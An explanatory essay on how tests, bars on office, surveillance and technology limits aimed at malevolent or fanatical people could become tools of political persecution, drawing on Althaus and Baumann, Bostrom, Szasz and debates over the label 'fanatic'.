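# How measures against malevolent people can become tools of political persecution

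## What anti-malevolence measures are and how they can be misused

An anti-malevolence measure is any test, rule, power or technical safeguard meant to keep cruel or callous people away from political power or dangerous technology. The idea took its present form in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), an essay about very large future harms. In it, Althaus and Baumann argued that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared a recognisable set of personality traits, that people with such traits often reach power, and that better tests could help prevent this. Psychiatric assessment, security vetting and official lists of extremists are older, related measures, and governments have used all of them against critics. New measures could also become tools of political persecution, which means punishing, confining or excluding people because of their opinions, associations or lawful opposition.

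### Malevolence and the dark traits

Malevolence, in this literature, is a strong and lasting disposition to harm others or to disregard their suffering. Psychologists usually measure it through four "dark traits", known together as the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little interest in right and wrong. A deputy minister befriends a colleague in order to collect secrets for later use.
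- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance joined to a craving for admiration. A mayor names three bridges after himself.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. A factory owner hears that a locked fire exit has killed two workers and asks when the line can restart.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. A prison governor attends beatings that he has no need to attend.

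Psychopathy and sadism are easy to confuse, but Paulhus and colleagues distinguish them in *Screening for Dark Personalities* by saying that psychopaths are indifferent to suffering, while sadists find it appealing. Their questionnaire, the Short Dark Tetrad, has 28 self-rated statements on a five-point scale, seven for each of four traits, including these two. Among 660 students, the correlations between the traits ranged from 0.20 to 0.51 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the traits overlap but are distinct. Statements about directly hurting people overlapped too much with psychopathy, so the sadism statements are largely about enjoying watching violence, such as fights and violent sports. Respondents can be shown the four groups of statements under the headings "special", "crafty", "wild" and "mean", because the word "dark" had proved too threatening in some government and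 business settings.

All four traits are matters of degree. Many people flatter a superior or enjoy a rival politician's mishap, but Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for the few whose traits are highly elevated. Likewise, the word "psychopath" refers to people at the far end of a scale, although it suggests a separate kind of human being. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, describe growing support for the view that psychopaths differ from other people only in degree, and *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* calls the phrase "a psychopath" "technically a misnomer".

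Somebody therefore has to decide where the far end begins. The standard clinical instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, on which an assessor rates twenty traits from an interview and the person's case history, for a total of up to 40 points. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reports that a diagnosis normally requires 30 points, but only 25 in some countries. A person who scores 27 can be a psychopath in one country but not in another. That may be tolerable in a clinic, where the cutoff helps to sort people for treatment. But if a law bars psychopaths from office, whoever sets the cutoff decides how many people lose the right to hold office.

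The checklist is also poorly suited to screening would-be leaders. Half of it concerns callousness, grandiosity and manipulation, and the other half impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people score high on the first half and low on the second, since patience and self-control keep them out of prison and away from psychiatrists. Paulhus (2014), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Dark Personalities*, similarly describes people whose traits are too mild for clinical attention and who can flourish at work. A test for leaders would have to find such people among candidates with clean records, so it would rest on a judgement of character, with little or no conduct that a court could examine.

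Some writers target beliefs as well as character. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, hatred of a demonised enemy and a readiness to use any violence for the cause. It treats fanaticism, too, as a continuum, and distinguishes it from strong moral conviction like that of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence. The distinction is reasonable, but King's enemies were unlikely to apply it to him fairly, and any official who screens for fanaticism has to judge people's opinions.

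### Kinds of measure

Proposals differ most in how many people they reach and in what happens to a person who fails.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What a flagged person faces |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for leaders | Candidates, ministers, chief executives, staff at AI laboratories | A warning to voters or employers, or rejection |
| Bars on office | Anyone who seeks a listed post | Exclusion by law |
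| Monitoring of the whole population | Everyone | A file, an investigation, possibly detention |
| Limits on access to technology | Anyone who wants powerful AI models, advanced chips or dangerous biological materials | Refusal of access |
| AI systems that judge their users | Everyone who uses the system | Refused answers, a closed account, a report to the authorities |

Althaus and Baumann compare a test for leaders to a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours, read psychiatric records and sometimes use a lie detector. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* (2024), a forum post that builds on their essay, says an employer or party could treat the result as one piece of information among others, or could reject everyone above a threshold. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile from the careers-advice organisation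 80,000 Hours, suggests that "non-malevolence" might become a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technologies, which would exclude anyone who failed the test.

Efforts to make tests for malevolence more accurate tend to lead to monitoring. Clever people can lie on questionnaires, so supporters of testing want measures that nobody can game. A commenter on *Reasons for optimism*, whose doctoral research was on this problem, replied that measures that are harder to game are also much noisier. Getting a clearer signal might require something as invasive as collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online. AI systems would make it easy to read all that text. Researchers on malevolence have already asked whether people's messages to a chatbot could reveal dark traits and help decide who keeps access to it. The chatbot would then be used both to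 monitor people and to penalize them.

Limits on technology need not depend on judging anyone's character. A lock on a laboratory door, for example, applies to everybody, but an official who grants licences person by person can refuse one to a critic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* favours controlling the computing power behind advanced AI and improving information security, to keep it from fanatical and malevolent people. Ben_N (2026), in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, accepts that the danger of misuse justifies precautions, but argues that broad or permanent restrictions on the most advanced models would make society less resilient, transparent and decentralised, and would start with physical chokepoints instead.

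### Four routes to persecution

A measure against malevolence can harm a legitimate opponent in at least four ways, which are often lumped together as "abuse" but call for different remedies. In a hypothetical republic, a Fitness Board interviews everyone who wants to stand for parliament, reads their records and excludes anyone who scores 30 or more on a psychopathy checklist. Irena Vos, a combative lawyer for the dockworkers' union, leads the opposition's list of candidates.

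Some wrong results are honest mistakes. The assessors are careful and have no opinion of Vos's politics, but she arrives exhausted and talks in a flat voice about a strike in which two men died, so they mark her as having shallow emotions. She scores 31, though she would have scored 26 a week later. Althaus and Baumann accept that any imperfect test will flag some harmless people and miss some malevolent ones. Such mistakes affect government and opposition alike, so they are unjust but not political, and a second assessment will often correct them. They also make deliberate abuse easier to hide, because once the public knows that the Board makes mistakes, nobody can tell from one wrong result whether it was deliberate.

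Biased assessors are also sincere, but their judgements favour one side. Suppose most of them share the government's outlook. They hear firmness when a minister insults an opponent, but contempt when Vos does it. Althaus and Baumann themselves observe that people are too eager to see political opponents as malevolent and too willing to overlook the misdeeds of their own side. A checklist that relies on interviews and case files leaves room for this bias. Each report looks professional on its own, and a second opinion from a like-minded colleague will confirm it. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares results across many candidates from different parties.

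Mission creep is the spread of a power beyond the threat that justified it to other people and purposes. In technology it is called function creep, which Bits of Freedom's *If we're serious about technology we need to stop creeping around* (2017) describes as the gradual widening of a system's use beyond its original purpose. In this version Vos passes her assessment and loses the election. Three years later parliament extends the Board's remit to judges, teachers and union officers, and adds "hostility to lawful authority" to the list of traits. Vos, who has led several lawful strikes, loses her union post. The Board's assessment of her may be accurate, but it now measures something other than malevolence.

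Althaus and Baumann note that tests for leaders might encourage personality testing in general. In discussing genetic selection against dark traits, they also imagine a regime that selects against all rebellion and independence by labelling them "antisocial tendencies". Yet some of this widening is intended. *Reasons for optimism* recommends starting with small organisations and flexible uses as stepping stones towards binding thresholds, and expresses the hope that commercial screening services will build a wider culture of testing. Its purpose is benign, and most new instruments spread in a similar way. But a later government with other purposes would inherit both the tests and the culture of testing.

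The crudest method is to label someone falsely on purpose. The president appoints a new director of the Board, who knows that Vos is no psychopath and signs the finding anyway. Althaus and Baumann briefly list this danger, writing that governments "might falsely brand political opponents as psychopaths". Better science would not prevent this and could make it worse. Their main argument for accurate tests is that, without objective evidence, people can dismiss a charge of malevolence as slander, whereas a test that everyone trusts would make a leader's character common knowledge. But people would also trust a false finding from a trusted Board. The director can also falsely certify the president as kind and humble. This is capture, in which the people a safeguard was meant to restrain, or one political side, gain control of it.

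### The dilemma of control

Suppose the Board has to stop a malevolent candidate who has the support of a third of the electorate, a good deal of money and friends in the police. A published score will not stop him, because his supporters will call it a smear, and Althaus and Baumann concede that some voters may even want a leader with dark traits. To keep him out, the Board's finding must be binding, take effect quickly, be hard to overturn on appeal and be enforceable against a popular politician who refuses to accept it. All of these features would be useful to him if he ran the Board. He would therefore want control of any measure strong enough to stop him, and weakening the measure until it was not worth capturing would probably let him through.

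The traits themselves make this harder, because dark traits, above all Machiavellianism and narcissism, often come with an obsession with power. The people a measure targets therefore have unusual reason to seek control of it, and they may also be the best at passing its tests. A patient, charming and unscrupulous candidate who deceives the assessors gains both the office and official confirmation of good character, and can then choose the next assessors. Restricting access to advanced AI raises the same difficulty, because someone must still control the technology. Ben_N's concern for decentralisation is partly about who that would be.

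The dilemma still leaves room for some measures. Police forces, courts and tax inspectors also hold powers that a tyrant would want, and free countries keep them. A ruler who already commands the courts can jail opponents without any personality test. It therefore makes sense to judge a measure by the powers it would add to those a government already has. A bar that covers forty senior posts gives a persecutor much less power than a file on every citizen does. A conduct-based criterion, which depends on what a person has provably done, gives less power than a rule about character, because a false charge then needs false evidence, and a court can test it. However, such a criterion also misses malevolent people who have carefully kept a clean record, and they were the reason for wanting a test of character.

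### Three views and what divides them

Supporters of early identification think malevolent leaders do so much harm that even imperfect tests are worth developing, with safeguards against misuse. Those who fear for dissenters argue that states will eventually use any official label for dangerous character against their critics, so nobody should create one. Advocates of limited power argue that institutions should prevent anyone, good or bad, from having enough unchecked power to do great harm, so that character matters less.

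In practice people mix these views. Althaus and Baumann think many of the promising political remedies already exist, in checks and balances, the separation of powers and democracy itself, but they also want tests. Others think the two approaches compete. Clare Diane, a researcher on malevolence, reports the argument that good governance and reducing the influence of dangerous people are mutually exclusive strategies, and that governance is more tractable and important. She notes in response that work on individuals is very neglected. A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, where one reader blamed imbalances of power, more than fanaticism, for atrocities such as the Mongol conquests. The reply was that the years of American dominance after 1990 were unusually peaceful, and that the values of whoever holds power matter most. The reader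 answered that any powerful agent's values can drift, so keeping it benevolent amounts to spreading power widely enough to hold it in check.

Part of that quarrel is about principle, but much of it depends on facts. A democracy can adopt a test with some confidence if only dictatorships have locked up critics as mentally ill, but there is much more reason to fear for dissenters if democracies have done so too. The case for testing also depends on tests that stay accurate when the trait is rare and do not flag one political side more than the other. It is weaker still if powers that legislatures grant against terrorists are regularly used on protesters, or if AI lets a government or a company score whole populations at little cost. It also matters to all three camps whether courts, independent commissions and divided control have ever withstood a government that wanted a particular verdict.

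## The case for identifying dangerous people in advance

Supporters of early identification argue that if enough Germans, Russians and Chinese had understood in time what Hitler, Stalin and Mao were like, fewer of them would have helped these men to power. Althaus and Baumann gather biographical evidence about these leaders. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Stalin turned on old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torture. Mao enjoyed watching torture. All three devoted considerable resources to their own personality cults.

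Cruel rulers may be a product of terrible times as much as a cause of them. Revolutions favour people who are willing to murder a rival, and power may harden whoever holds it. Althaus and Baumann accept both points, and grant that ideologies have plausibly shaped history more than personalities have. They reply that leaders with the same ideology have behaved very differently. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did much less harm. This is reasonable evidence that character matters, but it doesn't show how much, since both men also governed in calmer times. Althaus and Baumann also note that historians may look harder for cruelty in a ruler who killed millions than in one who did not. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders raise broader risks, such as war and failing institutions, "fairly weak", and 80,000 Hours is also unsure how large the problem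 is.

Supporters worry most about the harm a future tyrant could do. Stalin's death ended the worst of his terror, but Althaus and Baumann fear that technology could let a future ruler stay in power permanently, perhaps by escaping death. *What is malevolence?* (2024), a follow-up to their essay, considers the people who will control "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Even if these people were no worse than average, there would be a real chance that one of them would some day act malevolently. On this view, they are likely to be worse than average, because dark traits tend to go with winning and keeping power.

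### Why the worst people go unnoticed

Supporters of early identification most fear patient, self-controlled people, whom courts and doctors seldom see. *Reimagining malevolence*, a primer on the subject, adds that very violent people often end up in prison or dead, which limits the damage they can do. Existing tests therefore pick out the most visibly harmful people, who may not be the most harmful.

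Experienced politicians have also misjudged such people. Churchill said that poor Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin. Truman also had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Some of these remarks may have been diplomacy, as Althaus and Baumann point out, and many other people suspected the truth.

They argue that the suspicions achieved so little because they were not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. At a party conference, for example, sixty of a hundred delegates might privately think the favourite is a sadist. Anyone who says so alone risks his career or his life, and the favourite's friends will call it slander, so each of the sixty votes for the favourite and hopes that someone else will object. If all hundred delegates trust a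 test and hear the favourite's result together, each also learns that the others know it, and opposing him takes much less courage.

The remedy depends on a valid test, a strong norm that leaders must take it, and wide trust in the result. Trust is the hardest of these to imagine. Althaus and Baumann observe that some people saw Hitler, Stalin and Mao as monsters, while others saw them almost as messiahs. A psychologist's report would have had to persuade the admirers, who had their own newspapers and explained away bad news about their leader.

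### Measures that are hard to fake

Clare Diane considers questionnaires worse than useless for screening because clever people can fake their answers, but she thinks they are still helpful in anonymous research, where people have less reason to lie. Supporters have proposed several measures that they hope will be "manipulation-proof", as Althaus and Baumann put it.

The simplest method is to ask people who know the candidate. In a "360-degree" review, superiors, colleagues and subordinates all rate the same person. Althaus and Baumann worry that a malevolent person could charm, bribe or manipulate the raters. Clare Diane at first dismissed such reviews, but softened when a reader argued that malevolent people have trouble staying undiscovered and keep having to change their social circles. She still doubts that reviews would work as well on powerful people, whom supporters most want to test.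 A clerk's colleagues will probably speak freely, but a minister's staff may fear that he will work out who said what and punish them.

Some police forces run covert integrity tests. For example, a stranger might hand an officer a wallet full of cash, and a supervisor would later count the notes. The officer cannot prepare because he does not know it is a test. Clare Diane suggests considering such tests for other high-stakes positions, but accepts that keeping them unpredictable takes a lot of staff and money. Another drawback in politics is that somebody in authority would be setting secret traps for candidates, including opposition candidates.

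Other proposals would measure brain activity rather than behaviour. Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's reaction to a frightened face within milliseconds, and a magnetic resonance scanner can show which regions receive more blood. Althaus and Baumann hope that such methods might one day reveal pleasure, or a lack of distress, at the sight of pain. They expect this to need substantial scientific progress, and they acknowledge the ethical problem of judging people by their brains instead of their actions. Training a computer to recognise a malevolent brain is also difficult because the available examples are diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from the undiagnosed ones the test is meant to find.

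Measuring pupils is a cheaper method. Most people's pupils widen within two seconds of seeing something distressing, and psychopaths' pupils seem to widen less. People cannot directly control the smooth muscles that change pupil size. They can change it indirectly, for instance by doing mental arithmetic, but Clare Diane doubts that anyone could do so fast enough to imitate a normal first reaction.

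She cites two studies and says that both are too small to be useful on their own. One recruited 82 men from secure psychiatric hospitals in the United Kingdom. The pupils of the 25 who scored high on the callous and manipulative half of the psychopathy checklist widened less than those of the 27 who scored low. The other tested 73 male prisoners with histories of serious sexual or violent offences, and found weak links between smaller pupil responses and "meanness". The studies also have problems besides their size. The hospital comparison left out the 30 men with middling scores, and a test for public office would have to classify people like them too. The prison study measured meanness by questionnaire, the method that pupil tests are supposed to replace. We can't learn much from either study about a successful politician who is patient and has no criminal record.

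Because most of these effects are small, Clare Diane would combine several measures, ideally ones whose errors are unrelated. If two tests each wrongly flag one harmless person in ten, and their errors are unrelated, only one harmless person in a hundred will fail both. But if the same nervous people fail each time, one in ten will still fail both. Requiring two failures also means missing more malevolent people. If each test catches eight in ten of them, and the errors are again unrelated, only about six in ten will fail both.

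William McAuliffe objected that measures that are harder to game are also noisier. He began his doctoral research with high hopes for behavioural experiments and the analysis of people's writing, but lost most of that hope. In his experience, these methods are so noisy that gameable measures, though biased, tend to predict an individual's behaviour better. He also disputed that the subject is neglected, since psychologists who study personality and hiring have worked on faking for years.

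Clare Diane agrees with him about questionnaires but thinks most of the value lies in other methods, which have had less attention. She adds that a test need not be cheap or easy to use widely if it is only for a few very powerful posts. Limiting its use doesn't make it more accurate, however. A scan that misjudges one candidate in five has the same error rate however many people take it, and when few people take it, researchers have few cases from which to learn how often it is wrong.

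### Who would take the tests

The 2024 forum post on measuring malevolence proposes testing political candidates, civil servants, staff at AI laboratories, and staff at organisations inspired by effective altruism, the movement that produced much of this literature. A party could test a politician before letting him stand, before he becomes a minister, and before re-election or after alarming behaviour. The post presents the earliest stage as the most promising, because it is easier to reject an applicant than to remove somebody from a job. Testing could start in places such as smaller AI companies and bureaucratic jobs, where mistakes would do less harm.

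Althaus and Baumann would also screen for malevolence in any small group whose judgements will shape a very powerful AI system. More speculatively, they would screen the first people to have their brains copied into a computer, because those copies might come to dominate the economy.

Using a test result only as information seems safer than setting a binding threshold, because voters or employers can ignore a finding that looks political. This advantage shrinks as trust in the test grows, and the common-knowledge argument requires nearly everyone to believe the result. At that level of trust, publishing "highly malevolent" beside candidates' names will end most of their careers without a legal ban.

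The same post argues that noisy and imperfect screening is probably better than none. One precedent it cites is the lie detector, which American government agencies and police use extensively despite several court rulings against it and an accuracy that one estimate puts at 77 to 95 per cent. The comparison makes adoption look feasible, but it is also worrying because it suggests that institutions will keep using an unreliable test for decades if they find it convenient.

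### When anyone could destroy a city

A person with a sufficiently destructive technology might be able to do great harm without the followers and army that a tyrant needs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. No government could have collected all the glass and metal, so the few people willing to use such a device, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, could have destroyed cities. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If they make up one person in a million, there are about eight thousand of them today.

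Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but Bostrom suggests that some later invention may not be. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

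Changing or weeding out bad characters would do little to reduce this danger. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one such person, ten, or several thousand. If the true number is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step between one and ten thousand, halving the residual covers only about a third of one of the four steps. This lowers the probability of disaster by roughly 7.5 percentage points.

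Bostrom sees a use for screening in the first years after a dangerous discovery, while only specialists in certain laboratories can exploit it. Closer checks on applicants to those laboratories could allow time for other defences. Once anyone can use the discovery, his argument leads to watching everyone. In what he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious activity for officers to review. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

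Unlike this system, which would watch what people do, some of the alternatives Bostrom describes would single people out for what they might do. Frightened states might imprison anyone judged, on "unreliable indicators", to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. About ninety-nine of every hundred prisoners just above that threshold would never have tried. Bostrom does not recommend the policy, but he expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions milder versions, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous materials or making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. Either would require an official list of suspects, and a government could add its critics to it.

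Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. Waiting for a clear threat before building the system would avoid some of this risk, but he thinks the warning might come only hours or days ahead, while construction would take years. He therefore considers building it early and leaving most of it unused, and admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it. As a safeguard, he suggests designing the system to run only with the permission of several independent parties, each of which sees only the information it needs. He leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

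He also leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, which he says he discusses only briefly because they are already well known. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everybody condemns. This limit is important, but it does not apply to the equipment, since cameras that can find a bomb-maker can also find the organisers of a strike.

### How supporters answer the fear of misuse

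Althaus and Baumann mention in one sentence that opponents could be falsely branded as malevolent, and propose no specific safeguard against it. They spend longer on the objection that a test of character unfairly penalises people for traits they did not choose and may be unable to change, whatever they have done. They answer that selection procedures already do this, for example by favouring intelligence.

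Althaus and Baumann are most cautious about genetics. Since personality is partly heritable, future parents or governments might select embryos against dark traits, and they discuss excluding embryos in roughly the top 1 per cent of genetic risk. One danger is that a regime would select against rebelliousness. They also note that some narcissism or Machiavellianism may be useful in entrepreneurs and politicians, and that a population with too much trust would be easy to exploit. They conclude that campaigning publicly for such selection would be premature.

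One objection is that a totalitarian state would find the same tests useful. Supporters mainly reply that the stakes justify some risk and that the tests could be limited to a few posts. Althaus and Baumann think the tests would help even if only a few companies or government departments used them. They also expect candidates for very powerful positions to have an incentive to prove that they are trustworthy. Security clearances show that people accept deeply intrusive checks when a job is important enough. The analogy is weaker for elected office, because barring a candidate from an election also takes a choice away from voters.

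Clare Diane adds that good governance cannot fully protect an organisation from a malevolent member. She quotes a review of scandals at charities which found that the preventive methods researchers had studied, such as audits and internal controls, all applied to the organisation as a whole. The review called for more work on individuals, including training and staff evaluations. Such evaluations would not need personality tests, and they could address much misconduct without anyone having to decide who is a psychopath.

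More recent proposals rely less on testing people. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus co-wrote, recommends electoral reforms that reward compromise, and AI systems that refuse to help anyone stage a coup, including executives of the company that made them. It mentions screening individuals mainly when hiring the people whose ratings help train AI models. It also warns that trying to disempower fanatics at any cost would itself risk conflict.

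That warning has a historical basis. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist recalled the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. Western governments that presented themselves as defenders of freedom encouraged the massacres and supported them with intelligence. The reply condemned the killings and blamed them on fanatical anti-communism, though the people who backed them would have said that the communists were the fanatics. It named the separation of powers, universal rights and the rule of law as the protection against such crimes.

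## The case that such labels will be turned on dissenters

People who fear for dissenters can accept everything that supporters say about Stalin and still object to the remedy. They want to know who will control the label once it exists. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Labels such as "psychopath" and "fanatic" are elastic, so an assessor can stretch them over almost anyone who causes trouble.
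2. The people in power appoint the assessors.
3. Ruthless people compete hardest for power, and therefore for control of the assessors.
4. A scientific label discredits its target and lets a government act without a trial.
5. Sooner or later, then, a measure against malevolent people will strengthen the people it should have stopped.

### Szasz and the elastic label

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz (1960), in *The Myth of Mental Illness*, gave the best-known argument that diagnoses can be stretched. He argued that doctors can define a healthy body by its anatomy and physiology, but must define a healthy mind by psychological, ethical or legal norms. A psychiatrist who treats lasting hostility as a sign of illness assumes that people ought to be kind. If a man says that Communists are persecuting him, his belief counts as a symptom only if the psychiatrist thinks he is wrong. The same is true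 of a dissident who says that the police are following her, and a psychiatrist who works for the police has a conflict of interest in deciding whether she is right.

Szasz therefore asked who defines the norms, and "Whose agent is the psychiatrist?" A patient, an army, a company or a court may hire one. Szasz observed that a psychiatrist who works for a court can call the defendant insane but cannot testify that the people who wrote the law are the insane ones. Some diagnoses have served the powerful. *Mental Disorder*, an article on how psychiatrists define their subject, mentions "drapetomania", a supposed illness of American slaves who wanted to escape, and the "sluggish schizophrenia" attributed to Soviet dissidents.

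Szasz concluded that mental illness is real only in the sense that witches were. He still held this view in *The myth of mental illness: 50 years later* (2011), where he called psychiatry an arm of the state's coercive apparatus and compared psychiatrists who confine people to judges and jailers.

The historian of psychiatry Edward Shorter (2011), in *Still tilting at windmills*, replied that several disorders do have a basis in the brain. Severe melancholic depression, for example, goes with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and catatonia responds strongly to the sedative lorazepam. He also blamed ideas like Szasz's for many suicides among people who avoided treatment, though he gave no figures. A letter in reply, *whistling in the wind*, quoted the American Psychiatric Association's admission that no lesion or genetic abnormality yet serves as a reliable marker of a mental disorder.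 Both sides can be right, because a disorder may involve the brain even if no laboratory test can confirm a diagnosis. Without such a test, the diagnosis still rests on someone's judgement.

Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, had a better answer. In *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* (2012), by Phillips, Frances and colleagues, he grants that schizophrenia is not a single disease but denies that this makes it a myth. A diagnosis can be useful even if some people misuse it. This seems right, because patients with schizophrenia need help even when a government falsely claims that a critic has it, and abolishing the category would leave those patients without that help.

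However, this answer does little to rebut the political argument. A false diagnosis is believable because real ones exist. Frances himself warns that, in the wrong hands, a merely practical approach to diagnosis can lead to "commissars who treat political dissent as mental illness". Shorter, despite his scorn, agrees with Szasz that the American manual is a political document, because a committee decided its contents by bargaining.

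Psychiatrists have tried to make the label harder to stretch. Under the definition in the manual's third edition, which *What is in a name?* reproduces, a disturbance that lies only in the relationship between a person and society is not a disorder. In Phillips and colleagues' discussion, Jerome Wakefield proposes a stricter test, under which a disorder must be harmful and must also result from a mental mechanism failing to do what it evolved to do. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains that the second requirement is meant to stop psychiatrists from treating behaviour as an illness merely because society dislikes it. Drapetomania clearly fails Wakefield's test, because a slave's wish to escape does not result from any such failure.

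Wakefield concedes that identifying a failed mechanism is still "highly inferential and speculative". Malevolence is by definition a disposition to harm others or disregard their suffering, so an assessor who finds harm may assume that a mechanism has failed. Szasz's argument is therefore stronger against a test for malevolence than against the diagnosis of schizophrenia, his main target.

Still, a loosely defined label alone does not lead to persecution. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* recounts that in 1974 the British psychiatrist John Wing attributed Soviet abuses of psychiatry both to loose diagnosis and to laws that made criticism of the state a crime. The same label may do less damage in a country that protects free speech.

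### Who controls the assessors

The government will usually appoint and pay the assessors of any official test. That puts the assessors under pressure, but they may resist it. Judges sometimes rule against the politicians who appointed them, and Szasz himself allowed that a psychiatrist need not share an employer's values.

The claim that ruthless people compete hardest for power has more support, since dark traits often come with a desire for power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes a similar "propensity for power grabs" to fanatics. Those who compete hardest don't always win, but a measure usually outlives the government that created it, so a would-be persecutor needs to win only once. Suppose each change of government has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in someone who would capture the measure. The chance of this happening at least once in ten changes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰,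 or about 40 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance each time, it is about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, so "sooner or later" could mean within a lifetime or several centuries from now.

The calculation also leaves out the good the measure might do. If it kept out half of the people who would have captured it, the 5 per cent would fall to 2.5, and the chance of capture over ten changes would fall to about 22 per cent. A country with such a measure would have fewer malevolent rulers, but any who got through would have more power to use against their opponents. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the test works and how much power the measure confers. The capture argument alone cannot settle this, although its proponents often write as if it could.

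### A label in place of a trial

Unlike a criminal charge, an assessment of character does not require a provable act. Denying the finding may even count against the accused, since psychopaths are thought to be good liars. Szasz pointed out that psychiatrists can confine people because they might be dangerous, even though bodily illness does not normally justify taking away a patient's liberty.

This shortcut is most useful to a government whose courts are still independent. That is a reason for concern in democracies, where supporters of the tests hope to introduce them. But the shortcut exists only if the label has legal force, because a person with only a published score against them can still campaign. And if a government labels too many of its critics, the public may stop trusting the test, which would make it useless against malevolent people too.

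In a comment on Althaus and Baumann's 2020 essay, a reader argued that any research on measures of malevolence that nobody can fake would help to develop tools for a totalitarian state. The reader also doubted that even a mature science of malevolence would have kept the dictators of the twentieth century from power. Althaus and Baumann replied that probably not all such research was dangerous, but that the risk was certainly one to be aware of. They agreed that better science would not have stopped the dictators without reliable tests and norms for using them.

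This answer is candid, but it leaves open which research is safe. That probably depends more on the method than on the trait being measured. A questionnaire about enjoying violent films is of little use to a secret police force. A camera that reads involuntary reactions to pictures of pain could be much more useful, because an interrogator could replace the pictures with a portrait of the leader. Such a state could even use a test that really measures callousness, for instance to choose prison guards.

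### Abolitionists as fanatics

People have long used the word "fanatic" as a political weapon. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) notes that Martin Luther used it against peasants and field preachers, that Kant thought Taoists were fanatics, and that Nietzsche thought Kant was one. In 1816 William Wilberforce, a leader of the British campaign against the slave trade, answered the charge by telling the House of Commons that if it was fanaticism to feel for the sufferings of his fellow creatures, he was among the most incurable fanatics at large. In 1836 Senator John Calhoun told the United States Senate that the abolitionists were waging "a war of religious and political fanaticism". Fanaticism has also been treated as a mental disorder, and a Boston medical journal published case histories of it in 1880.

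On one view, the word expresses only the speaker's disapproval. Katsafanas takes this possibility seriously, but notes that people also use "psychopath" and "egoist" loosely, and that philosophers can still define such words exactly.

Quassim Cassam writes in *Fanaticism* that fanatics trample on other people's ideals and interests in pursuit of their own "perverted" ideals. They refuse to question those ideals, see every compromise as a betrayal, and will sacrifice themselves and others. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison accepted the label of fanatic but hardly fits this description. He admitted he was unsure of some of his opinions and invited arguments that might change his mind. He rejected all use of force and believed that even a slaveholder had a conscience he could reach. He demanded immediate emancipation partly as a tactic, because the more he asked for, the more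 his opponents would have to concede to meet him halfway. Cassam calls him a radical, meaning someone who seeks sweeping change and is willing to go outside ordinary politics to get it.

In *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, Katsafanas (2024) objects that Cassam's definition of fanaticism includes a moral judgment of the cause. If two people think and behave in the same way, but only one of them serves a bad cause, Cassam would call only that one a fanatic. This is awkward in the case of the abolitionist John Brown, whose cause was just but who looks very much like a fanatic. Brown believed that he was an instrument of Providence. In 1856 he and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their houses and hacked them to death with swords, and eighteen people died in his raid on the armoury at Harpers Ferry in 1859.

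Katsafanas therefore locates the fault in the person's psychology. He distinguishes fanaticism from devotion, the wholehearted commitment of someone like Nelson Mandela, who made great sacrifices for his cause. In his earlier paper, he identifies four traits of fanatics: they hold certain values sacred, need to treat those values as unconditional to hold themselves together psychologically, feel threatened when other people do not share them, and identify with a group that shares them.

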